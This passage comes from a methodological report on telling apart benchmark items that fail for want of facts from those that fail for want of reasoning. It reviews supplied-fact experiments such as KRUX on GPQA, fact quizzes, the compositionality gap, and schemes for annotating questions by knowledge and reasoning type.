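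- The sheet lacks a fact that the solution needs.
- The answer key is wrong, or the question has more than one defensible answer.
- The solver doesn't understand a term on the sheet, or ignores the sheet.
- The solver reaches the right answer but makes an arithmetic slip, runs out of time or text, or writes the answer in a form that the marking program rejects.

The wrong answers help distinguish these. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 35 of 40 attempts with the facts supplied, an expert should check the answer key. Scattered wrong answers are more typical of guessing. The expert should also try to reach the keyed answer using only the fact sheet, which tests the sheet and the key together.

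Finally, a solver may do worse with the facts. One of the facts may be false, or may draw attention to an irrelevant part of the problem. The solver may have used a shortcut to answer correctly closed-book, then abandoned it when given the facts. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case the solver could have used the facts to reach the correct answer and been marked wrong.

Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2010) point out in *Losing it* that the normalized gain leaves out such losses, because it is calculated as if right answers never became wrong. An average over a benchmark can hide them completely. If the facts turn 20 items from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the average is the same as if they had only turned 10 from wrong to right, so testers should report the two numbers separately. For a single item on which accuracy falls, Marx and Cummings suggest dividing the loss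 by the largest possible loss. A fall from 14 correct answers to 7 is then −0.5, meaning that half the correct answers were lost.

### Varying thinking time as well as facts

A solver might fail because it has too little time to think, so it is natural to vary thinking time too. Calderon and colleagues did this by switching models' built-in thinking on and off, and by asking models without that feature to write out their steps. A tester can also compare a base model with a version of it trained to reason, as Li and colleagues did. Combining two levels of thinking with the presence or absence of facts gives four conditions. Here are some invented accuracies for an item without answer options:

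| | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 30% | 45% |
| Facts | 40% | 85% |

The rise from 30% to 85% has no single split between the facts and thinking, because each one's contribution depends on which the tester adds first, and neither order is more correct. If the facts come first, they add 10 points and thinking adds the other 45. Thinking adds only 15 points when it comes first, which leaves 40 for the facts. The gains from adding each one alone total 25 points. The remaining 30 appear only when the solver has both, presumably because it needs time to work out what follows from the facts.

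Giving the model the facts raises its score by 10 points when it isn't thinking and by 40 when it is. Averaging the two orders would credit the facts with 25 points and thinking with 30. These add up to the right total, but they don't predict the result of any actual change.

The item's label also depends on whether the model can think before answering. Without thinking, the model fails more than half the time even when given the facts, so the item is reasoning-bound. With thinking, supplying the facts raises its accuracy from 45% to 85%, so the same item is recall-bound. A label should therefore state how much thinking the solver could do.

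Thinking can also help a model recall the facts on its own, in which case supplying them adds less when the model has time to think. Calderon and colleagues found strong evidence that thinking helps recall, using questions that each depended on a single fact. They first checked whether a model could complete the fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model could complete but did not reliably recall when asked, compared with at most 20% of those it couldn't complete. These questions need almost no inference, so most of the improvement probably came from better recall.

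*IsoSci* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about science problems. The benchmark contains 144 pairs of problems that have the same reasoning structure but require facts from different fields. If thinking improved inference, it should help with both problems in a pair, so *IsoSci* classes a gain on only one as dependent on knowledge. It classes 63 of 69 gains from reasoning modes (91%) this way. That may be an overestimate, since a model can also improve on only one problem by chance, and the result applies only to short problems. Still, an improvement from extra thinking is not good evidence that an item is reasoning-bound.

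### Quizzing the solver on each fact

A solver that succeeds only when given the facts may not have known them, or it may have known them but failed to recall them. A preliminary quiz can separate these cases. The tester turns each fact on the sheet into its own question and asks it without showing the item. If the solver fails a quiz question, it probably lacks that fact. If it answers the whole quiz correctly, fails the item closed-book and then solves it with the sheet, it had the facts but didn't use them. The item is recall-bound in both cases, but different aids are likely to help. A solver that lacks the facts needs a reference work, while one that has them may need only a prompt to list what it knows before answering.

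*SciPredict* used such a quiz in its study of experimental predictions, and every model scored above 70%. This may help explain why supplying the full sheets of background facts raised prediction accuracy by only about three percentage points on average.

*A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) uses quizzes to screen the people who judge talks about research papers. Each quiz has one question per background concept, with a clearly correct answer that does not depend on reading the paper. The questions should test understanding without being trivial or requiring an advanced derivation. This procedure is easy to adapt to a fact quiz, with the benchmark item taking the place of the paper.

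The direction of the question also affects recall. A model may correctly answer that vitamin B12 contains cobalt when asked about B12, but fail to name B12 when asked which vitamin contains cobalt. Calderon and colleagues found that, among the facts GPT-5 could complete in context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. The quiz should therefore ask for the fact in the direction that the solution uses. It should also omit answer options, because models had no trouble with reversed questions when they only had to recognize the right answer.

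Even a well-written quiz can fail to detect knowledge that a model has. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts in context, but without thinking they failed to reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them.

#### The compositionality gap

Models often pass the quiz and still fail the item. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace this finding to Press and colleagues (2022), who tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. The models consistently failed combined questions even when they could answer both of the simpler ones. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap.

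Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models, using tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author. They calculated how often a model got the combined question wrong when it had got every part right. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same developer. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Larger models had smaller gaps up to a point, but Llama 3's gap did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

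Some of these errors look like reasoning that stopped halfway. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models had the facts for nearly every step but answered only 11 to 14 of the questions correctly. A model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites consistent evidence from studies of models' internal workings, which found that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer correctly but doesn't use it in later layers.

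Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, came close to running a full supplied-facts test. They built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and kept a question for a given model only if that model could answer a separate question about each fact in the chain. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models then had to answer without thinking. They answered 37–64% of the two-fact questions correctly from memory and 100% when the facts were in the prompt.

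The simplest explanation for this improvement is that these models can combine two facts in their context but often can't combine two facts they have to recall. Missing knowledge can't explain it, because the models had already passed the quiz. The prompt also included 16 similar chains as decoys, so the models are unlikely to have improved because the relevant facts were picked out for them. They couldn't fall back on memory either, because the names were invented. The same explanation may account for some of the benefit of thinking, since a model that writes down a fact then has it in its context.

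Under this report's definitions, the two-fact questions that the models got right only when the prompt supplied the facts are recall-bound, even though the models knew every fact. On six-fact chains, Kimi answered only 29% correctly with the facts in the prompt, and the other two models did no better than chance. Most of those questions are reasoning-bound for a model that isn't allowed to think.

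How a model learned a fact may also affect whether it can use it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Passing a quiz on newly taught facts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason with them.

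### When the solver is a person

People remember items, so one person can't attempt the same item 40 times. The tester needs many people, randomly assigned to see the item with or without the facts. The accuracies and the resulting label describe a population, such as second-year medical students, rather than any individual. The sample-size formula still applies, so detecting a 10-point gain like the orbit item's would take about 373 people in each group. A 50-point gain like the enzyme item's would take about 12 in each, although the approximation is rough for such small groups.

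*SciPredict* needed fewer people because its experts answered each question without the background facts and then again with them. But a second look can improve an answer even if the facts are useless. A study could measure this effect by having some participants answer the question twice without the facts.

Open-book examinations come closest to testing, on a large scale, how people perform when they are given the facts. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared a closed-book examination that 320 second-year medical students took in 2019 with one that 337 students took in 2020 with free use of the internet. Two of the researchers sorted the questions into those that tested recall and those that required understanding or application.

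If the internet supplied only facts and the sorting was accurate, scores should have risen much more on recall questions than on questions of understanding and application. The difference was modest. Average scores rose from 73.0% to 88.7% on recall questions and from 70.4% to 84.4% on the others. By the formula above, open books removed 58% of failures on recall questions and 47% on the others.

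One possible reason is that many students fail questions about understanding because they lack a fact. Another is that websites contain explanations and worked answers as well as facts. The comparison is also seriously flawed because the two years had different students and shared only 16 of 128 questions, and nobody supervised the students who took the 2020 examination at home.

Other studies disagree about whether open books help. *STEM exam performance*, a meta-analysis of science and engineering examinations, found an average open-book advantage of 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.0), but three of the studies it included found no significant difference. *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations* (Joseph, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a small study of nursing students, reported an average score of 13 with books and 10 without. *Evolving Assessment in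 Medical Education*, a review, describes two earlier papers that found similar results in both formats.

Preparation may explain some of the disagreement. According to Physics World's *Why now is the time to change bad exam habits*, numerous studies have found that students prepare less for open-book exams and spend a lot of time looking things up. Students who know in advance that an exam is open-book therefore arrive knowing less than they otherwise would. In a supplied-facts test, participants shouldn't know beforehand whether they will get the facts, and they should have enough time to read them.

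A whole book also demands more searching than a sheet of selected facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. It tested a model on 19 questions that each combined two facts about drugs. The model answered none without help, 6 with all 500 facts in the prompt, and 15 with a system that retrieved only the relevant facts. That system also broke each question into two lookups, so it did some of the reasoning.

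Formula sheets are closer to the sheets used in the supplied-facts test, but the evidence on them is thin. In an informal survey that a teacher described in Inside Higher Ed, most students used a single page of notes to check their work and avoid errors. The page didn't seem to help them with material they hadn't already understood, as we would expect if the remaining difficulty lay in reasoning. Unlike a sheet that someone else wrote, though, these notes were part of the students' revision, and Physics World argues that preparing such notes makes students review and organize the material.

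Even when the labels are meant for human supervisors, a cheap first round with models is useful. It can expose suspicious answer keys and sheets that leak the answer before the tester recruits anyone, so people can spend their time on items that are fit to test.

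## What happened when models were given facts taken from a stronger model's reasoning

Li and colleagues ran a version of the supplied-facts test, called KRUX (Knowledge & Reasoning Utilization Exams), on GPQA. They released the study in August 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They extracted background facts from the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. They then gave these facts to two much smaller open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which answer most GPQA questions incorrectly.

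### From a reasoning trace to a list of facts

R1 first attempts a question and writes a reasoning trace. It is then given the trace and asked to list every distinct piece of knowledge in it, such as a definition or a mechanism, each in a self-contained sentence that omits the details of the example. Finally, the solver receives the list followed by the question. Li and colleagues ran this last stage five times, with the facts in a different random order each time, and averaged the scores.

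Conference slides by Li and colleagues show part of R1's list of facts for a question about why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply also needs a variable voltage. The correct answer is that varying the voltage avoids saturation, a state in which the motor's iron core can hardly be magnetized any further. One fact on the list is that induction motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. This implies that the voltage must change with the frequency, but a solver must still work out what would go wrong otherwise. Another fact, which relates the motor's speed to its number of poles, is irrelevant to the question.

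R1 wrote its traces without the answer key, whereas GPT-5.4 started from the correct answer when it wrote the explanations in *KLEAR*. The facts taken from R1's traces can still reveal R1's own conclusion, which is often correct, and they may be false where R1 was mistaken.

To check for leaks, Li and colleagues read the facts extracted from 300 traces. None of the lists referred to details of the question or its options, revealed the final answer, or added anything to the trace. If the 300 were a random sample, the true share of lists that break any of these rules is probably below 1%. But the rules allow facts that reveal the path to the answer, and the reviewers may have applied them leniently. For example, one GPQA question asks which of four things plays no part in a certain process. In the published list for this question, R1's facts describe one of the four as "not directly involved"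 and another as "unrelated", so a model that accepts these facts has only two options left. The list extracted from Qwen's own trace for the same question states that the process does not involve one of the options. Removing every sentence that echoes an answer option would have removed all of these statements.

### How much the facts helped

Li and colleagues tested the two models and several versions that they had trained further. The maths-trained versions learned from long maths solutions by an earlier release of R1, which contained no science. These are the GPQA scores:

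| Solver | No facts | Its own facts | R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen, maths-trained | unclear | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama, maths-trained | unclear | 36.2% | 53.8% |

Two cells are unclear because the paper gives each maths-trained model the same figure, to two decimal places, without facts and with its own facts. The figures also match for the other four versions that Li and colleagues trained, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

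The paper reports that R1's facts improved accuracy by at least 20% over the original models and at least 10% over models trained to reason. These percentages appear to be relative. R1's facts raised closed-book accuracy on GPQA by 11.9 percentage points for Qwen and 15.4 for Llama, and by about 9 for both on LabBench, a benchmark of tasks from biology laboratories. With the facts, Qwen and Llama each beat the best reasoning-trained model built on them by only 4 to 6 points.

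Li and colleagues conclude from these results that retrieving the relevant knowledge is a critical bottleneck. But the net share of failures removed was only 18% for Qwen and 21% for Llama on GPQA, and 13% for each on LabBench, so most failures remained. The residual difficulty on GPQA was 53% for Qwen and 56% for Llama, or 70% and 75% after correcting for guessing. Li and colleagues attribute gains to missing knowledge and persistent errors to limits in reasoning, and by that rule reasoning would be the larger obstacle.

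That reading also goes too far, because some of the remaining failures have other causes. Some of R1's traces must have been wrong, and others may have reached the right answer without stating every fact they relied on. Bad traces are unlikely to explain all of Qwen's errors, since they would have to affect more than half of GPQA. Separate scores for the questions that R1 answered correctly would show how much bad traces matter.

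Small models also often fail to use the facts they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models of up to 7 billion parameters a passage that contained the answer. On questions the 7-billion-parameter model did not already know the answer to, it gave the exact answer only 14.6% of the time, or about 21% with more lenient marking. An automated classifier labelled 61% of its failures as text with no meaningful connection to the passage and 24% as refusals. These were lookup questions that required little inference, so a model of this size can fail even when given the facts, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the inference.

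Reasoning training and supplied facts made largely separate contributions. Qwen scored 13 points higher with R1's facts than with its own before maths training, and 14 points higher after it. For Llama, the gains were 14.5 and 17.6 points. Maths training added about 5 to 10 points, depending on the model and the facts. The facts therefore helped more than the training did, but this compares one list of facts with one course of training, and a better course might have helped more than the facts. On LabBench, the maths-trained Qwen did no better than the original when both had R1's facts (41.2% against 41.4%).

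All these figures are averages, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular question demands knowledge or reasoning. In their slides, Li and colleagues describe a step towards classifying individual questions. They collect the questions that a model answers correctly when given the facts, exclude those it may have got right by chance, and retest the rest with the facts in a new order.

### Did the facts leak the reasoning?

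Besides reading the lists, Li and colleagues tested for leakage by giving each model the facts from its own traces. They reasoned that a material change in accuracy would mean the extraction had added facts or leaked steps of the solution. Accuracy hardly changed (first two rows of the table).

The stable score in this test can't rule out leakage from R1's traces. If every list gave away the conclusion of the trace it came from, Qwen would repeat its own earlier conclusions, right or wrong, and still score about 35%. R1's leaked conclusions would raise Qwen's score, because R1 is right more often. The stable score does show that R1 wasn't improving the lists with its own knowledge while it extracted them, and that a list of facts on the right topic is not enough to raise accuracy.

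In a second test, Li and colleagues added distractors to the facts, using science questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. For each question, they mixed R1's facts with the facts for five other questions in the same subject and shuffled them. They argued that if the lists helped mainly by encoding the steps of one solution, the extra facts should substantially reduce or eliminate the gain.

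| Solver | Its own facts | R1's facts mixed with others | R1's facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 64.9% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, maths-trained | 66.9% | 71.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama, maths-trained | 59.7% | 63.3% | 69.0% |

Across the eight models tested, the average gain fell from 8.5 points to 5.6, so about two-thirds of it remained. That share ranged from 38% for the maths-trained Llama to 92% for a version of Qwen trained on science.

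Li and colleagues take the surviving gain as evidence that the facts are general knowledge, but every prompt still contained the question's own facts. A fact that rules out an answer option still does so in a longer list, and a solver can easily ignore facts about lenses when the question is about pulleys. The experiment is more informative about selection, since it suggests that up to a third of the original gain came from receiving only the relevant facts, although the longer prompt may account for some of the loss. Replacing the question's own facts with those of its neighbours, instead of mixing the two, would better test whether the gain depends on the content of the question's own facts.

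The gain also depended on which model extracted the facts from R1's traces. When Qwen3-30B did this instead of R1, the gain on GPQA over a solver's own facts fell from 13.0 to 8.5 points for the Qwen solver and from 14.5 to 10.5 for the Llama solver. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the gains were 11.7 and 12.5 points. All the traces came from R1, so much of the variation probably comes from what each extractor wrote down. For a problem about converting cups to gallons, R1 listed the conversion factor and two general rules. Qwen3's list also included a warning that people often give the answer in the intermediate unit, which is advice on solving the problem rather than a background fact.

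### Facts that the models already knew

Li and colleagues wanted to find out whether the small models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. They extracted facts from the traces of the maths-trained models, which outperform the originals on science questions despite having learned no science in the extra training. They then wrote a multiple-choice question for each fact.

The original and maths-trained models did about equally well on the quiz. On facts from GPQA questions, Qwen scored 72.3% before maths training and 73.0% after, while Llama scored 70.9% before and 68.9% after. Maths training had evidently taught them little of this knowledge.

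Even so, the original models did better with facts from the maths-trained models than with their own. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen scored 59.0% with its own facts and 63.7% with those from its maths-trained version, which scored 66.9% with the same facts. These facts therefore closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest presumably reflects better use of the facts. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model recall relevant knowledge it already has.

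If they are right, some of the items that Qwen solves only with the list depend on facts it has already learned, and more training on science texts might not help with those items.

The evidence for this conclusion has gaps. Equal averages don't show that the two models know the same facts, and more than a quarter of the GPQA quiz answers were wrong. A multiple-choice quiz also tests recognition, which Calderon and colleagues found easier for models than recall. Leakage is another possible explanation, because the maths-trained models are right more often, so any conclusions in their lists would be more likely to be correct. For example, on the GPQA question with four candidates for a process, the maths-trained Qwen's list includes comments on whether three of the four are involved.

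*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) also counts unreachable knowledge as a knowledge problem. It defines a knowledge bottleneck as a point in a solution where further reasoning doesn't let the model reliably access, reconstruct or use the information it needs. To find these points, it has the model continue several times from the same place, and classifies the problem as one of execution if any attempt succeeds and one of knowledge if none does. This method needs no fact sheet, but if the model can never make a particular inference, the method would label that a lack of knowledge too. Supplying the facts at the points where every attempt fails would help tell the two cases apart.

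### When supplied material turns right answers wrong

KRUX reports only averages, so it doesn't show how many answers went from right to wrong when the facts were added. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports gains and losses separately for 10,198 multiple-choice questions modelled on two professional finance qualifications, the CFA and the FRM. The system searched a library of financial functions, such as formulas with defined inputs and outputs, and added to the prompt those that seemed relevant. Nobody had confirmed that these were the functions each question needed, so this tests retrieved material rather than a complete fact sheet.

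DeepSeek-R1 answered 79.75% of the questions correctly without help. With the basic search, 505 wrong answers became right and 538 right answers became wrong. With a more elaborate search, which followed links between related functions, 509 wrong answers became right and 500 right answers became wrong. GPT-4o, which answered the questions by writing short programs, lost 1.3 points of accuracy with each method.

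The starting accuracy explains much of this. R1 began with about 8,100 right answers and 2,100 wrong ones. The basic search rescued 24% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 7% of the right ones, but R1 had so many more right answers that the gains and losses cancelled out. A solver that starts at 35%, like Qwen on GPQA, has a much larger share of wrong answers to rescue and a smaller share of right ones to spoil. Some rescues may also be luck, so a rescue doesn't prove that a question is recall-bound.

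Irrelevant material caused part of the harm. For GPT-4o, a second model judged which functions were relevant and found none for 7,002 questions. GPT-4o answered 72.1% of these correctly with the basic search, which supplied no functions, and 71.0% with the elaborate search, which supplied three anyway. On the 2,225 questions with exactly one function judged relevant, GPT-4o did better with the elaborate search, at 63.2% against 60.3%. The elaborate search supplied three functions here too, so this comparison can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their number.

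Lin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to decide when to add the functions, using only the question and the record of the model's first attempt. On 5,088 unseen questions, the classifier added them 404 times, which corrected 55 wrong answers and made 35 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 70.83% to 71.23%. The small gain suggests that it is hard to tell from a question and a first attempt whether more facts would help.

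All 17 models tested missed the same 188 questions in the dataset, but 141 of those lacked a table, a chart or the description of a case that several questions had shared in the original material. A list of financial facts can't replace that material, so these questions would look reasoning-bound in a supplied-facts test, even though a perfect reasoner couldn't solve them.

### Stronger models and other fields

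The best models now fail too few GPQA questions for an experiment like KRUX, so evidence about them has to come from harder or less familiar material. The largest gains appear where the supplied text contains the answer. *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists of facts and supplies the Wikipedia page that the annotators used. Every model improved far more with the page than with extra thinking, though none reached a perfect score. With the page, the strongest models did almost as well on complex questions as on simple ones. Smaller models still did worse on the complex ones because they had trouble combining table columns or extracting nested details.

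Supplying the page also changed the ranking. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without the page, but higher than both with it. Closed-book scores had mostly measured what each model remembered, and they poorly predicted how well it could use the facts.

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 639 medical questions built from published reports of unusual patients. Each question describes a patient for whom the standard options have run out and asks for the next step. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% with retrieved reports, so retrieval removed up to 59% of its failures. But the collection it searched included the reports behind the questions. Lee and colleagues had changed details such as the patient's age and added irrelevant illnesses, but kept the correct treatment or test the same.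 A model could therefore succeed by matching the patient to the report and copying what the doctors did. Even when given the right report directly, models made a significant number of errors, at least some of which must come from failing to connect the report to the patient.

Results from law depend heavily on the task. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam. With the original settings, the model fell into loops and ran out of space before answering. Changing the settings alone added 19 to 23 marks, and retrieved legal texts then added another 17 to 25. A tester who hadn't changed the settings first could have blamed the failures on a lack of legal knowledge or on poor reasoning.

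Results differed on the essay part of the exam. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts chose the relevant statutes for each question and marked the answers out of 100. Compared with prompts that contained only example answers, adding the statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1 and OpenAI's o3's from 29.4 to 30.5. With 21 answers per condition, o3's gain is too small to interpret, and its marks in individual subjects moved by six points or more in both directions. Both models are now old, but they lost well over half the marks even when given the relevant statutes, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in applying the law or writing the essay.

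Some background supplied with legal questions is closer to a worked solution than to a set of facts. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its American bar exam questions with a supporting passage. For the historical questions, a law student searched for a passage that supported the correct answer. For the questions from a commercial practice book, the passage was the explanation in the answer key. That explanation may apply the law to the case in question, so a gain from supplying it would be weak evidence that the model lacked knowledge. The student's passages are less likely to have this problem, though the student also chose them with the correct answer in view.

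The evidence from physics is less direct. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) gave a frontier model worked examples and a symbolic algebra program. The model still sometimes applied the background equations incorrectly or misread a problem because the real solution seemed trivial. Adding examples written to address a particular mistake made that mistake less common. The study covered one model and one class of problems.

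*PRL-Bench* (2026) classified models' mistakes on problems from physics research. Wrong formulas or concepts made up 47% of GPT-5.4's errors and 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and the paper attributes such errors mainly to insufficient knowledge of physics. But a model can know the right formula and still choose the wrong one. Supplying the right formula among several plausible ones would show whether the model lacked it or failed to see that it applied.

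Facts seem to help least when the task is to invent something. *MLS-Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to improve machine-learning methods. It gave them a web search tool, derivations from the papers behind existing methods, or textbook background. The gains were generally modest, and the agents could match them by revising their work a few more times without the extra material. *MLS-Bench* concludes that the agents have access to enough knowledge but struggle to turn it into ideas they can test. But its tasks have no single reference solution, so nobody can check whether the textbook passages included every fact a better method would need.

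## Labelling questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require

Annotation takes much less work than the supplied-facts test. An annotator only has to read the question, so annotation can cover thousands of items, including those that the best models already answer correctly. A "knowledge" label is a prediction that a typical solver who fails the item does so because they can't recall the facts it requires.

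Annotators can label a whole item or each step of its solution. The next section covers step-by-step annotation, along with step counts.

### Writing the categories and instructions

Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), a group of university and IBM researchers, tried to make whole-item labelling systematic in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*. They used questions from the Challenge Set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of school science exam questions. The Challenge Set contains only questions that two simple text-matching programs got wrong. ARC's creators had already sorted 100 of these questions by type, but had given one example of each type instead of defining it.

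Boratko and colleagues defined seven types of knowledge, such as basic facts, definitions and the purpose of something, and nine types of reasoning. Among the reasoning types, "linguistic matching" means lining the question up with a sentence that contains the answer, and "multihop" means combining at least two separate pieces of evidence. Annotators could choose several types from each list and ranked them by importance.

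Two types, algebraic and physical model, appear on both lists with nearly identical definitions. Both lists also use the same example for "algebraic", a question about the electrical resistance of an aircraft's navigation unit. The scheme therefore can't separate knowing a formula from applying it in calculations.

The instructions also have to specify what the imagined solver can look up. Annotators imagined having an ideal source of knowledge when they assigned knowledge labels, and a competent student with access to Wikipedia when they assigned reasoning labels. What the student finds can change the reasoning label because, as with fact sheets, a more specific fact leaves less to infer. One of the paper's examples is a question about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. If the student finds a sentence saying that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, the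 question only requires matching. If the sentence is about plants, the student must also know that trees are plants and combine the two facts, which makes the question multihop.

Researchers also have to choose whether to show annotators a solution. Boratko and colleagues' labelling screen hid the correct answer at first to avoid biasing annotators, but they could click on an option to check it. This works for school science because most adults can solve the questions or at least follow them. An annotator who can't solve a graduate-level question can only judge how it looks on the surface. Showing the solution fixes that, but the label then describes only that solution, and a step that took insight can look obvious once written down. If there is time, annotators could label each question before and after seeing the solution, and the researchers could keep both labels.

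### How far annotators agree

Ten annotators labelled 192 questions, with at least three labelling each. Boratko and colleagues measured agreement on the type each annotator ranked first, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| | Knowledge types | Reasoning types |
|---|---|---|
| Published kappa | 0.342 | −0.683 |
| Questions on which all annotators agreed | 64 of 192 | 27 of 192 |

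They concluded that annotators can label knowledge reliably, but don't agree on reasoning beyond chance.

The figure for reasoning is almost certainly an error, because with three or more annotators per question, Fleiss' kappa can't fall below −0.5. The paper also lists how many questions received each label from at least one annotator, from a majority and from all of them. If we assume three annotators per question, these counts give a kappa of 0.342 for knowledge, exactly as published, and about 0.21 for reasoning. Chance alone would produce unanimous reasoning labels on about five questions, well short of 27. So the annotators did agree on reasoning, but only weakly, and less than they agreed on knowledge. (Boratko and colleagues describe any kappa above 0.2 as good, which is generous. By that standard the corrected figure for reasoning would just pass.)

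To settle disagreements, they used Kemeny's voting rule, which chooses the ranking of labels with the smallest total distance from the annotators' rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of labels they put in opposite order. The average distance was 2.57 for knowledge and 6.57 for reasoning, so the annotators disagreed about more than which reasoning type came first.

Boratko and colleagues then sorted the questions by their top label and ran six question-answering systems on them. The systems did not do significantly better on any type of question, but the experiment was too weak to show whether the labels are related to difficulty. Overall accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 26.5%, about what guessing among four options would achieve, and a system that is guessing will do equally badly on every type. Some groups were also tiny, with eight algebraic questions and one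 analogy question.

While labelling, the annotators could also search a collection of science texts and mark the sentences that helped to answer the question. These sentences were more useful for diagnosis than the labels. On 47 questions, a neural reading system answered 7 correctly with sentences from an automatic search and 27 with the sentences people had marked. This was in effect a small test of supplying the facts, and the marked sentences halved the system's failures.

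### Two labels, three levels or two axes

Newer benchmarks tend to use fewer categories, and language models often assign them. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) labels each of its 4,460 difficult medical exam questions either "Reasoning" or "Understanding". "Understanding" covers every question that needs little or no reasoning, whether it tests recall or the ability to read a medical image. *AnesSuite* (2025) sorts its 7,972 questions about anaesthesia into three levels: factual recall, a mix of recall and elementary reasoning, and complex decision-making.

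*ARK* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,750 queries labelled by the knowledge and reasoning they require. For each query, a search system must find the one matching image or document. Every query has a subject, such as chemistry or art, and those that need reasoning also have one or more of six reasoning skills. An overall label records whether the query demands knowledge, reasoning, both, or only perception.

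| Benchmark | Overall labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | Understanding; Reasoning | Whether a Reasoning item also needs rare knowledge |
| AnesSuite | Recall; hybrid; complex reasoning | How much knowledge an item at the top level needs |
| ARK | Perception; knowledge; reasoning; both | How much of each an item needs |

Suppose a question describes a patient with a disease few doctors have heard of, and the solver has to identify the disease and then work out which of two treatments is safe. This takes both rare knowledge and careful inference. Under a scheme with only two labels, the question counts as Reasoning, as does a puzzle that uses only facts every medical student knows. A research team that relied on the label would not know that its human supervisors also need the rare facts.

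A third level doesn't solve this problem because it still puts knowledge and reasoning on a single scale, though it spares annotators from forcing mixed items into one of two groups. The puzzle and the question about the patient with the rare disease both go in the top level. The hybrid level also combines items that solvers fail for different reasons.

ARK's overall label does distinguish these cases. In one of its examples, finding a picture of a leafy seadragon requires knowledge but hardly any reasoning, since anyone who knows the animal will recognise it. Finding a cartoon that alludes to a historical event can require both. But the label shows only whether an item requires knowledge or reasoning, not how much of each. The item's subject doesn't show this either, because a "chemistry" question can require the formula for water or an obscure reaction. Annotators could instead rate each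 item twice, once for how specialised its facts are and once for how much inference it needs. That would take longer, and the ratings would probably vary more than yes-or-no answers.

On the English questions in *AnesSuite*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89% correctly at the recall level, 82% at the hybrid level and 77% at the top level, while GPT-4o scored 81%, 72% and 59%. The levels therefore track difficulty, but they may not isolate reasoning, since complex cases can also involve more obscure facts.

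MedXpertQA's two labels, Reasoning and Understanding, are less consistently related to scores. Zuo and colleagues argue that reasoning-trained models improve more clearly on Reasoning questions, as they should if the labels are good. In line with this, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 4.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B on Reasoning questions and 2.6 points lower on Understanding questions. But DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by similar margins on both, 14.0 points on Reasoning and 12.4 on Understanding.

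#### Who assigns the label and who checks it

For MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues considered asking experts to label the questions but decided that GPT-4o was reliable enough. They gave it each question with the correct answer and an expert's explanation. Experts then reviewed 890 of the labels and judged 39 (4.4%) wrong. For AnesSuite, DeepSeek-R1 assigned the levels using detailed guidelines and examples, and the researchers selected 60% of the items for manual review.

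A reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it without working out their own, so the 4.4% probably underestimates how often an expert would have chosen a different label. A better check is to have the expert label a sample without seeing the model's labels.

Annotators' agreement with a final consensus also can't be compared directly with agreement between annotators working independently. Some of ARK's annotators have kappas of 0.74 to 0.79 with the consensus they helped reach, while Boratko and colleagues report a kappa of 0.342 between independent annotators.

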